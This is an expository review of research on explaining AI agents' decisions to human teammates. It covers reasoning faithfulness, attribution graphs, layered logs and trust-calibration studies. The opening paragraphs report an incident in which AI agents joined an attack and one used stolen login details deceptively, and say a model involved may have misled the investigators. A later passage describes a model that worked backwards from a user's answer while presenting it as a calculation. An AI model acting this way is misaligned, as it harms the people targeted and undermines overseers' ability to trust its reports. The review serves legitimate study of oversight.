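METR is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. The analysis agents missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One summarised an agent's use of stolen login details without making clear that this was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself supplied about 5% of the agents involved, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose.

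They could not replay any decision of the main model, an internal one behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it. The table therefore lists the motives the agents wrote down, and no one tested whether removing one would have changed the decision. With access to the model, they could have told an agent, for example, that the scorer checked nothing and seen whether it still joined the attack. METR's earlier argument gives some reason to trust the text of the long technical plans, since the agents needed that text to keep track of their work. But an agent can act on a general inclination to help other agents without reasoning it through in writing, so such an inclination could easily have shaped decisions without appearing in the text.

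The text also couldn't show where that inclination came from. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their behaviour, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR wants future investigations to cover that. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised the narrow scope, OpenAI's right to remove material and the use of a model that had taken part in the attack. However, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice with more data after they pointed out gaps, and METR states that the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

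### Setting stated reasons beside actions

The Hugging Face investigators had to find the agents' reasons in free text written in fragments. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent state its reasons in a fixed format before each action, so that software can compare the stated reasons with what the agent does. The paper tests this on language models playing poker against each other and against simple programs with fixed strategies.

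At each decision, the trace contains the agent's short explanation and a structured record of its intended action and the factors behind it. It also contains the agent's numerical profile of each opponent, with traits such as aggressiveness and willingness to take risks. The agent updates this profile during play. The trace also includes the results of a check in which a second language model and a set of fixed rules compare the stated reasons with the action and with facts from the game, such as the chance of winning the hand. If an agent folds a strong hand and says it folded because the hand was weak, the rules can detect the contradiction.

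Before the players could see any shared cards, most explanations were consistent with the action and the state of the game. Once shared cards were on the table, many more contained contradictions, implausible justifications or gaps, with little difference between the later stages of a hand. Wang and colleagues conclude that stated reasons become less faithful as decisions get more complex.

This result does not necessarily contradict METR's finding that models put more of their reasoning into the text on hard tasks, because the two studies measured different things. METR checked whether the text contained steps that the model must have taken, while TriEx checks whether the stated reasons agree with the action and the cards. A made-up reason can pass the TriEx check, and an agent that misjudges its chances and accurately reports that misjudgement could fail it. The checkers also became less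 reliable in the later stages, which may account for part of the decline.

The language models that acted as checkers agreed only moderately with the fixed rules, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They were much better at judging whether an agent had overestimated or underestimated an opponent's trait, which they got right at least 94% of the time. Wang and colleagues recommend using such checkers to sort and rank explanations, but not relying on the exact scores the checkers give.

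The opponent profiles allow a stronger test, because the researchers could edit a profile and replay the decision. They raised or lowered one trait, left the rest of the prompt unchanged and ran each condition 50 times. The agent's action changed in about 26% of cases, and nearly 90% of those changes were in the expected direction. Repeated runs with the unedited profile did not show this pattern. The agents were therefore using the profiles to some extent, which nobody could have established from their explanations alone.

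### Tracing a decision inside the network

Someone with access to a model's weights and activity can compare its account with the computation itself. Individual units are little help, because one unit often responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore developed the attribution graph, a diagram of how parts of a network contributed to one particular output. Their *Circuit Tracing* (2025) builds it in these steps:

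1. They train a second set of units, called features, to reproduce the output of part of each layer. Training keeps most features inactive at any moment, which makes each one more likely to stand for something a person can recognise.
2. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One might respond to mentions of Texas.
3. They run a prompt through the original model and hold fixed the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. Where the features fail to reproduce the model's activity, they add the difference as an error term.
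4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the output.
5. They remove the features that contributed little and group similar ones.
6. They suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

With the attention patterns fixed, the fourth step is simple arithmetic:

contribution of A to B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

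The total input to a feature is the sum of these contributions. If a "Texas" feature received 6 from "Dallas", 2 from "state" and 2 from error terms, "Dallas" would supply 60% of its input, and the 20% from error terms would remain unexplained.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had therefore used Texas as an intermediate step without writing it down.

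The researchers also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was roughly in the low nineties. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Only 95 fits both results. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens.

The model's explanation of its addition was clear and gave the right result, but it did not match the features that had produced the answer. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately, by being corrected on its results. The language models that narrate other systems' behaviour can also give clear explanations that do not match how that behaviour was produced.

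In another case, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, which it could not calculate itself. The user said they had got 4. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from 4 to find a cosine value that would produce it. In its written reasoning, the model presented that value as the result of a calculation. In planted-hint experiments, researchers infer this kind of influence from a change in the answer, while the graph shows the steps by which the user's number influenced the model's answer.

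The published cases are the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the error terms leave part of the computation unexplained, and because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another. A specialist needed a few hours to make sense of the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. At that rate, nobody could trace a whole Hugging Face transcript, although a specialist with access to the model could trace one decisive moment in it.

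Researchers can use other methods to answer narrower questions with less effort. A probe is a small program trained to recognise one thing from a network's activity, such as whether the network's next answer will be correct. Young mentions research that looked for such information in models' activity when their written reasoning lacked it. In activation patching, researchers copy part of the activity from one run into another and see whether the output changes. Wang and colleagues note that conclusions from patching depend on how researchers set up the experiment and can be misleading.

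The addition example also raises the question of which internal representations a model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues studied such "verbalizable" representations in work published in July 2026. Questioning the model can show the rover's operator what drove a decision only if the model can put that cause into words.

### During the work and afterwards

Raza and colleagues sort methods of making agents transparent partly by who needs them and when. For a language-model agent, the division is fairly sharp:

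| Source of reasons | A teammate during the work | A specialist before or after |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Can read it, if the provider shows it | Can search many runs for patterns, mostly with the help of other models |
| Planted hints | No use | Can test in advance which kinds of influence a model tends to leave out |
| Reasons and beliefs in a fixed format | Could check a stated belief against what she knows | Can change a belief and replay the decision |
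| Attribution graphs, probes and patching | Could at most receive an alarm from a probe that a specialist had built | Can examine single decisions, given access to the model's weights |

Written reasoning is most useful to a teammate when it contains something she can check. If the rover's model writes that the corridor to B is blocked and her camera shows a wet, empty floor, she can spot the false belief within seconds, even if it wasn't the only reason for the turn. If the reasoning includes a plan, she can also stop it before the rover carries it out. But if the text doesn't mention radiation, she can't conclude that radiation played no part in the decision.

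The operator may not see the model's full reasoning, either. Providers often treat raw reasoning as a trade secret, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty excerpts of it word for word. If she sees only a summary or the final answer, she is like Young's reader who misses most of the acknowledgements. Automatic monitors can read the full text for her, and OpenAI now runs them whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power. But these monitors look for misbehaviour and wouldn't alert her to a mistake about a reflection on the floor.

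## Choosing what to show a teammate, and at what level

An explainer usually has far more information about a decision than a teammate can use. VISTA let users click on whatever interested them, and the narratives planned for Allied IMPACT could drop branches that an operator didn't need. Either way, someone has to decide what to show first and what to show only on request.

### Layers in a log

In *Layered Disclosure*, Riley, Stone and Veloso (2000) decided what to show, and at what level, separately for each log line. They were developing a team for the simulation league of RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. In this league, 22 software agents play on a simulated field, acting ten times a second on incomplete information about their surroundings. When a player kicked the ball towards its own goal, the developers often couldn't tell whether it had a wrong estimate of its own position, had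 a wrong estimate of the ball's position, or had kicked the ball as planned.

They therefore had each agent keep a log in which every line has a time and a number from 1 to 50. Low numbers are for goals and high numbers for what the agent perceived. This is part of the log of player 5 at time step 838, put into plain English:

| Levels | Contents | Player 5 at step 838 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Goals | I have the ball (level 5) |
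| 11–20 | Choices of action | Dribbling to the goal, since there is room (17) |
| 21–30 | Details of those actions | The way to the target point is clear of players (25) |
| 31–40 | Internal state | Discarding my estimate of the ball's velocity (35) |
| 41–50 | Perceptions | I see the ball and opponent 9 (45) |

Developers can log exact values as well as the conditions that depend on them. If a rule requires x to be more than 45, a list of the rules that fired shows only that x was high enough. But values of 46 and 10,000 may indicate different faults.

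The log contains only the agent's own view, so the developers also needed to see what was really happening on the field. Their software replays a recording of the game. The viewer can pause it and pick a player and a depth, and the software displays the log lines from that moment. This works in simulated soccer because each agent keeps a good enough estimate of the game clock. For physical robots, Riley and colleagues suggest lights that flash in a set sequence, which a camera would record along with the robot's actions. If the log and recording aren't matched in time, a viewer can follow the agent's reasoning from its perceptions but can't check those perceptions. In the waste store, a matched camera recording would show an empty, wet corridor at the moment the rover logged an obstacle.

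In one game, two defenders seemed to pass the ball back and forth near their own goal, which is dangerous. The upper layers of the log showed that neither player was trying to pass, so the fault was not in the passing code, where a developer would naturally look first. Player 2 was trying to clear the ball (kick it away from the goal), and player 5 was trying to dribble it towards the opponents' goal. Both intentions were reasonable, but player 5 had kicked the ball backwards.

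The developers looked deeper into player 5's log. The ball had appeared so far from its predicted position that the agent discarded its estimate of the ball's velocity and calculated a new one from the ball's past and current positions. They eventually found that the ball had collided with the player, which made this calculation invalid. The wrong velocity had spoiled the dribble, and the developers became more careful about when the agents estimate velocity this way.

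### What a top-level summary hides

Someone who read only the top layers would have learned that player 5 was dribbling towards the opponents' goal. That accurately described the agent's intention but didn't explain why the ball went the other way. A top-level summary hides mistakes in perception and execution. The rover's explanation that it was avoiding an obstacle has the same weakness on the wet floor.

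A summary of a single moment can also hide a fault in the top layer itself. In another example, two defenders started in a good position but failed to catch an attacker. At most moments their goals looked sensible, with one going for the ball and the other getting in the attacker's way. The developers found the fault by listing these top-layer goals over 36 time steps, without looking at the lower layers. The players were repeatedly swapping roles. Player 2 switched 11 times in less than four seconds and kept losing time by turning to face a new direction. The list also showed that the agents were often unsure which team had the ball, which affected their choice of role.

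Riley and colleagues say the tool helped them make several improvements to their team, which won the 1999 championship with a combined score of 110–0. But they did not run a comparison without the tool, and its users had written both the agents and the log lines. A teammate who had written neither would probably struggle to understand an entry such as "OurBreakaway() == 0".

### What, why and what next

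Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from what an operator needs to know. Their model, known as SAT, follows the three parts of situation awareness, which are a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For the rover, the three levels might look like this:

| Level | What the display should show | Example |
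|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing: its state, goals and plans | Driving to C to take the next reading |
| 2 | Why: its reasoning and the constraints it considered | There is an obstacle on the way to B |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain it is | Arrival in 2 to 4 minutes; the obstacle may not be solid |

People do not have to work through these levels in order. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time might need only the proposed action and its expected result, which are levels 1 and 3. A display can also present a reason without words, as in a map they describe where the vehicles that could reach a target soonest have the largest icons and those best equipped for the task have the most solid ones. An operator can then quickly see why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle.

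Uncertainty is harder to display well. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but the same change written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold improvement. Chen and colleagues recommend considering ranges and graphics instead of single probabilities, although they acknowledge that no method has been established as the best. They expected extra information to increase operators' workload but not always their trust, since information that reveals an unreliable system should lower trust.

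*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) compared different amounts of this information. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a plan and offered a backup. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions.

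Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, gives the accuracy figures (those in the top row follow from the increases in the review):

| What the display showed | Accepted the recommendation when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The plan only | 76% | 55% |
| The plan and the reasons for it | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, the reasons and the uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

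Neither workload nor response time increased with the extra information. A person who accepted every recommendation would have been right in five missions out of eight. At the rates in the table, participants were right in about 5.5 when they saw only the plan, so their own judgement added little. They were right in about 6.4 when they also saw the reasons, and in about 6.9 when they saw the reasons and the uncertainty.

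The reasons probably helped because they let people compare the factors behind the plan with what they had learned elsewhere. One of the statements about uncertainty was that fog's effect on speed was unclear. Participants did not reject more of the good plans, so these statements did not simply make people more suspicious. The fullest display added only information about uncertainty, without a separate prediction of the outcome, so the experiment did not test everything in level 3. The agent was also wrong unusually often, and people may check reasons less carefully when errors are rare.

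In other experiments, more detail did not always help. Bhaskara describes one by Wright and colleagues in which an agent recommended changes to a convoy's route. Participants accepted fewer bad recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When it also gave the age of the fog report, most of this benefit disappeared. The age affects whether the report should be believed, but participants had to work out its significance for themselves. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a study of a robot that carries supplies for soldiers. Showing predictions helped people understand the robot's reasoning and anticipate its future state, but adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement. A designer therefore can't assume that showing every level will work best.

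### Depth and audience

Many designers choose information according to who will read it. Chakraborti, Fadnis and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizations for an Explainable Planning Agent*, describe Mr. Jones, an assistant for an IBM meeting room that works out what task a group is doing and helps plan it. They argue that developers need to see how the software searched for a plan, while users would rather know why the plan is better than others. Even then, there can be too many reasons to show. The display for one plan greyed out 11 of its 30 conditions because the plan would still have been the best without them.

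Levels of depth give more or less detail about the same decision, whereas levels of audience answer different questions about it. The rover's operator may want to know whether she can clear the way to B. An engineer may want to know how the vision software classified a patch of floor, and a nuclear inspector may want to know which safety rule applied.

*Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues, 2021) recommends observing and interviewing people at work before designing explanations, to establish what each group needs explained, why they need it, how to present it and when. Cabour and colleagues were applying this approach to aircraft maintenance, and had not yet measured how the resulting explanations affected users.

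Designing for an audience means predicting its questions, and the prediction can be wrong. A soccer log for spectators might reasonably stop at each player's intention, but a spectator who saw player 5 kick the ball backwards would want to see the layers below. It therefore seems best to choose what a person sees first by her role, and to let her open the lower layers if the first view doesn't match what she observes.

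### Telling people only what they are missing

The right amount of information also depends on what a person already knows. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) point out that earlier planning software explained its plans using its own model of the task, although the person often had a different one. A model here means the facts someone plans with, such as what each action requires, changes and costs. In model reconciliation, the explainer compares the two models and tells the person just enough to make the system's plan the best one in her model too.

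Suppose the rover has to drive from A to B. The operator expects it to take the direct corridor, which she thinks takes 4 minutes, but it goes through C, which takes 7. The rover's model contains four facts that hers lacks:

- A pallet leaves only a narrow gap in the corridor, which adds 2 minutes.
- The corridor floor is wet, which adds 2 minutes.
- A new speed limit applies near the drums in the corridor, which adds 2 minutes.
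- The camera needs a minute of calibration at B, whichever way the rover comes.

| What the explainer tells her | Direct corridor | Through C | Route she would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 min | 7 min | Direct |
| The pallet | 6 min | 7 min | Direct |
| The pallet and the wet floor | 8 min | 7 min | Through C |
| All four facts | 11 min | 8 min | Through C |

Two facts are enough, so the explainer can leave out the other two. In general, if M is the person's model and E is the set of facts the explainer adds to it, a complete explanation of a plan π satisfies

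cost of π in (M + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (M + E)

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, describes finding such an explanation as a search through the sets of facts the explainer could provide. Explainers often look for the smallest set that works.

Most why-questions don't specify a foil, and the method partly solves this problem. If the explainer knows the person's model, it can calculate which plan she expected and use that plan as the foil. The operator doesn't have to ask why the rover avoided the corridor, because her model already predicts that the rover would use it.

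A decision may have several smallest explanations. In the example, the pallet and the speed limit would do equally well, and so would the wet floor and the speed limit. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value such alternatives differently even when they are equivalent in theory. The operator would probably rather hear about the pallet, which she can have moved, than about a speed limit she can't change.

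The smallest explanation that gets a teammate to accept a plan can also mislead her about what will happen if she changes something. If the explainer mentions only the pallet and the wet floor, and she has the pallet moved, she will expect the corridor to take 6 minutes and the rover to use it. But the rover also accounts for the speed limit and the calibration, so it still calculates 9 minutes for the corridor and 8 through C, and it goes through C again.

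The explainer also needs to know what the person believes. In most experiments this is easy because the researchers decide which facts to withhold. In a workplace, the explainer would have to guess, perhaps from her training or from what it has already told her. If it wrongly assumes that she knows about the wet floor, it may mention only the pallet, and the rover's route will still look wrong to her. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study* (2018) adds that even with a model of the person, it is hard to account for how she thinks and what she prefers.

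The corrections go only one way, from the system's model to the person's. If the rover has mistaken a reflection for an obstacle, the explainer will try to add that obstacle to the operator's model. The explanation accurately describes the rover's planning, but it makes her model of the corridor worse. She needs a way to see the evidence, such as the camera image, and to correct the rover.

### Spreading the explanation over the task

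Even a short list of facts can be hard to absorb at the start of a demanding job. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that splits the list and gives the person each part when it is needed. In one example, a man has no coffee beans, an early meeting and a broken car. His voice assistant mentions the beans when he is about to make coffee and waits until he needs to call a taxi to mention the car.

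The explainer predicts the plan the person expects and finds the first action where it differs from the real one. Just before that action, it supplies the facts needed to remove the difference, and then it repeats the process. A fact that it gives later may make an earlier action look wrong, so the researchers tried three rules for choosing each part:

- **Match the plan so far.** The new facts must make the next step understandable without casting doubt on earlier ones.
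- **Match only the next action.** This suits a busy person who is unlikely to reconsider what the robot has already done.
- **Match any equally good plan.** If several plans would seem best to the person, the robot's actions so far need to fit only one of them.

They tested these rules in an online study with a simulated Mars rover. Participants supervised 30 actions and judged whether each was questionable, while also solving spatial puzzles. The researchers inserted two random actions that participants were supposed to question. They also left facts out of the introduction, such as the rover's limited storage and the need to calibrate its camera, so that some correct actions would look strange without an explanation.

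| When people received the explanation | Correct judgements | Actions questioned, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| In randomly chosen parts during the task | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| In parts that matched the plan so far | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| In parts that matched the next action | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| In parts that matched any equally good plan | 87.2% | 4.9 |

People who received well-timed parts also reported less workload than the other groups. Random parts led to worse judgements than a single complete explanation, so splitting the information helps only if each fact arrives before the action it explains.

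The results are less informative about whether people would notice a real mistake. Zakershahrak and colleagues recruited 150 people and discarded the responses of 56 as invalid because those people had failed to identify the two inserted actions. The better scores therefore come mainly from fewer objections to correct actions. The researchers excluded between 10 and 12 people from each group of 30, which suggests that the timing made little difference to how many people caught both mistakes.

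Calculation time may also limit when a system can explain itself. On five versions of a standard rover planning problem, a laptop took from 29 seconds to more than five minutes to find the smallest complete explanation. The third rule took about 2 to 50 seconds. The delay doesn't matter if the explainer can do this work before the task begins, but an operator who asks about an unplanned turn may not be able to wait.

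### When a system has no levels to show

Riley and colleagues could sort their log because they had written the agents. The program already had separate parts for choosing a role, handling the ball and estimating its velocity, and they decided which lines to record from each part and how deep in the log to place them. They suggest that software that plans by breaking tasks into subtasks would be a good starting point, but developers would still have to add the agent's perceptions and internal state.

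If a trained neural network controlled player 5, the log would have no readable goals to put in its top levels. The network has layers, but these are stages of a calculation, not levels that run from goals to perceptions. Engineers could write a program that tracks the player and prints "dribbling to goal" whenever it carries the ball forward, but that would describe the player's movement, not its intention. When the ball went backwards to a teammate, the program might well print "passing", the same wrong guess people made from watching the game.

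Engineers can supply the information for some levels of the SAT model more easily than for others. They can take the system's current action from its commands and estimate its chance of success from earlier runs. The reasons for its actions are the hardest to supply, because engineers have to obtain them by counterfactual replay or from a stand-in model, and the weaknesses of those methods carry over.

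One design draws the content of the explanation levels from checks outside the decision process. In Cao, Crandall and Goodrich's *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, designers list the assumptions that a robot's decision software relies on and write a small program to test each one. A separate model then learns from past trials how broken assumptions relate to failure. The paper demonstrates this on a simulated robot arranging blocks on a table, with 47 trials for training and 19 for testing. At one point, the robot's explanation gave a 5% chance of success, but 75% if the assumption that it could grip the blocks had held. When that assumption held a little later, the estimate rose to about 75%. Both 75% figures came from the same model, so their agreement is not independent evidence of the robot's true chances.

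This method could work beside a learned policy, but the designers would first have to know what the policy assumes. Someone would also have to translate the results, because names such as "hasPossession" mean little to anyone but the designers. Cao and colleagues suggest that a language model might do this, but they had not yet tested their explanations with users. A language model can make up reasons, so a display for a learned system should label each reason with its source. The operator could then tell a recorded sensor reading from the result of a replay or a language model's guess.

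## What explanations do to human teammates

An explanation can be faithful, short and well timed without changing how well a person works with a system. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, paired people with a software agent to fetch coloured blocks in a simulated building. Each team had to deliver six blocks in a set order as fast as possible. The players could not see each other, and they could see the blocks in a room only from inside it, so without coordination they might search the same room or fetch the same block.

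The agent had a belief-desire-intention design, so it could state the goal behind each action. Both versions sent messages about what the agent saw and did, for example that it was going to Room B3. One version also gave the goal, such as searching for an orange block. Sixteen people worked with both versions.

| Measure | With goals | Without goals |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 596 seconds | 593 seconds |
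| "I had a good idea of what the agent was doing" (out of 7) | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| "I understood the reasons behind the agent's behavior" (out of 7) | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| People who found the amount of information about right | 15 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

The explanations gave people a better sense of what the agent was doing, but the teams were no faster. People's sense of the agent's reasons hardly changed, even though the explanations added only reasons. Harbers and colleagues suggest that people could usually work out the reasons from the actions. They also suggest that reading the messages may have taken as much time as it saved, and that many participants assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate. Some participants lost time by confusing colours such as yellow and light green. Completion times varied so much that a study of this size could have missed a real difference of half a minute.

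### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Studies of explanations often claim that people "understood" or "trusted" a system better, but these words can refer to very different results.

| Outcome | How researchers can measure it | What the measurement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ask people to rate it or choose between several | Whether it is true or useful |
| Feeling that one understands | Ask people how well they understand the system | Whether they really do |
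| Predicting the system correctly | Ask what it will do next, then check | Whether they can use the prediction while working |
| Relying on it only when it is right | Count how often they follow right advice and reject wrong advice | Why they made each choice |

Harbers and colleagues measured the team's speed, people's liking, and their feeling of understanding. They did not ask people to predict the agent's behavior, and the agent never gave bad advice, so the study could not test whether people would reject it.

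Over-reliance is following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. An explanation that makes people more suspicious of all of a system's advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, so a study has to include both right and wrong advice to show that people rely on the system more selectively.

### A robot that reports its own uncertainty

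*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports such a study, using a simulated robot that scouts buildings for danger. The robot makes its decisions with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions without being sure of the facts. It cannot observe directly whether a building is dangerous, so it calculates the probability from its sensor readings and then picks the action with the highest expected reward.

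Suppose the robot calculates a 20% chance that a building is dangerous. Its designers have set a reward of −100 for an injury to its teammate and −5 for the delay from putting on protective gear. If the teammate follows the robot's advice, the expected reward is 0.2 × (−100) = −20 for calling the building safe and −5 for calling it dangerous, so the robot calls it dangerous.

The explainer has a sentence template for each part of this model. When the robot makes a decision, the explainer calculates the relevant value and inserts it into the template.

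| Part of the model | What the sentence reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The robot's decision | I think the doctor's office is safe |
| Belief | The probability behind the decision | I am 67% confident |
| Effects of actions | How likely an outcome is | You have a 33% chance of injury without protective gear |
| Observation | What the sensors picked up | My sensors found traces of dangerous chemicals |
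| Sensor model | How often a sensor fails | My camera misses armed gunmen 30% of the time |
| Reward | What the action gains or costs | The gear will slow you down a little |

For the chance of injury, the software adds up the possibilities, weighting each by the robot's belief in it:

chance of injury = Σ b(s) × P(injury | s, no gear)

Here s is a possible state of the building and b(s) is the probability the robot gives it. If the robot gives chemicals a probability of 30%, and chemicals injure an unprotected person 90% of the time, the robot reports a 27% chance of injury from chemicals. These sentences are faithful because the robot uses the same numbers to make its decisions. Producing them requires a model that people have already divided into named parts, and a trained network has no such parts.

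In the trial, each person completed three missions with the robot, searching eight buildings in each. After the robot reported on a building, the person decided whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and about 30 seconds to take off. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it was killed in the simulation, and the team had to search the whole town again.

One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe. Each version gave either its recommendation alone, its recommendation with a confidence percentage, or its recommendation with the readings from its chemical sensor, camera and microphone. The analysis covered 140 people recruited online, in six groups of 18 to 31.

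| Measure | Recommendation only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty robot** | | | |
| Trust in its ability (out of 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Feeling of understanding (out of 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| **Reliable robot** | | | |
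| Trust in its ability (out of 7) | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Correct decisions | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Successful missions | 77.4% | 94.7% | 91.7% |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure except how often people followed its recommendations. With the reliable robot, no difference was statistically significant. People still rejected about 7% to 12% of its recommendations, although all of them were right.

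The faulty robot was wrong about one time in six, so always following it would have produced about 83% correct decisions. People who heard only its recommendation did worse than that. The averages also give a rough estimate of how selectively people relied on it. If a is the share of right recommendations they followed and b is the share of wrong ones, then

decisions that followed the robot = (5/6) × a + (1/6) × b

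correct decisions = (5/6) × a + (1/6) × (1 − b)

Solving these for each group gives the following estimates, on the assumption that everyone received the same share of wrong recommendations:

| What the faulty robot gave | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | about 78% | about 57% |
| Recommendation and confidence | about 96% | about 28% |
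| Recommendation and sensor readings | about 91% | about 34% |

By this estimate, explanations reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which is good evidence that they can help people judge when to follow a robot. But the robot's mistakes were unusually easy to spot. Its other sensors still worked, so when the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might pick up a hostile conversation, and the conflict lowered the robot's confidence. A learned system can be highly confident and wrong. If the rover's vision software assigned 95% confidence to the reflection on the wet floor being a solid object, that confidence would make the operator less likely to question it.

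People were less selective in their trust ratings than in their decisions. Those who received confidence percentages trusted the faulty robot about as much as the perfect one (6.15 and 6.18). Wang, Pynadath and Hill suggest this may have been reasonable, since a robot that signals when it may be wrong is more useful than one that doesn't. They are more worried that people who saw only a percentage felt they understood how the robot made decisions. The percentage gave them no information about that process, and they had no way to learn that the camera was broken. The study did not test whether anyone's understanding was correct.

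*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), by the same researchers, adds an explanation that failed. It gave the readings of the chemical sensor and the camera but not the microphone, so people had nothing to check the camera against when it found no gunmen. With the faulty robot, people who received this explanation made 74.0% of their decisions correctly and succeeded in 43.0% of missions, no better than people who received no explanation. In an early analysis, it improved only people's feeling that they understood the robot's decisions.

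The other figures in that paper come largely from the same participants, so they do not independently confirm the first set. The paper also reports that all 18 people with incomplete data had been in groups that received explanations. Some may have skipped questions or left because they found the explanations tiresome. If so, the remaining participants were more patient than ordinary users.

### Watching a partner's decision tree

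Someone who works alongside a system, rather than judging its advice, has to keep track of it while doing another job. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied this in Minecraft, where a person and a software partner worked together on a house of 89 parts that only the person could build. The partner gathered wood and stone, made tools and planks, and left its surplus in a shared chest.

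Two small decision trees controlled the partner. One guessed whether the person was building, chopping or crafting, and the other used that guess to choose the partner's next action. The researchers wrote these trees by hand and used them directly, so the display showed how the partner really decided, unlike a tree fitted to a network afterwards. They compared three displays:

- **No explanation.** People saw only the partner's own view of the game, which was also on screen in the other two conditions.
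- **A status phrase.** A few words gave the output of each tree, such as "Chop Birch Wood".
- **The decision tree.** People saw the whole tree, with the branch in use highlighted.

In one experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. The researchers interrupted them every two minutes to ask multiple-choice questions about the three parts of situation awareness. Neither explanation helped people report what was happening, probably because they could already see it. Both helped them understand how the partner made decisions, and Paleja and colleagues report in their supplement that the tree helped more than the phrase. Only the tree significantly improved answers about what the partner would do next, or would do if the situation changed. Because the questions had right answers, these gains are in actual understanding and prediction.

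A separate experiment tested whether better prediction made teams faster. Thirty people built the house alone, then once with each display. They believed they were working with three different partners, but all three ran the same program. Their solo times fell into two clusters, and the researchers called the 13 slower players novices and the 17 faster ones experts.

| Players | With the status phrase | With the decision tree |
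|---|---|---|
| Novices | Faster than with no explanation | No faster than with no explanation, and slower than with the phrase |
| Experts | Slower with explanations than without, taking both kinds together | Slower with explanations than without, taking both kinds together |

Experts were also slower when the display covered both of the partner's decisions instead of only its choice of action. So the display that had been best for prediction did not help either group finish sooner. Paleja and colleagues think that reading a tree while building took too much of the novices' attention. They suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative partner, so any time spent on the display was wasted.

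This account is plausible, but nobody measured where the players were looking, and their workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays. The groups were also small, and the researchers sorted players into them only after seeing how fast they built. Even the novices had at least 20 hours of experience with the game. An expert might have gained more from a partner that behaved unpredictably.

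Both novices and experts nevertheless rated the partner with the tree as more intelligent, closer to them and a better teammate than the partner with no explanation. If the researchers had only asked for opinions, they would have recommended the tree, even though it did not help either group build the house faster.

Explanations do not always require this much attention. In the earlier experiment on recommended plans for unmanned vehicles, extra information did not slow people down. Their task was to judge a plan, which included reading the reasons for it, whereas the Minecraft players had to stop building to read.

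### Checking the work of language-model agents

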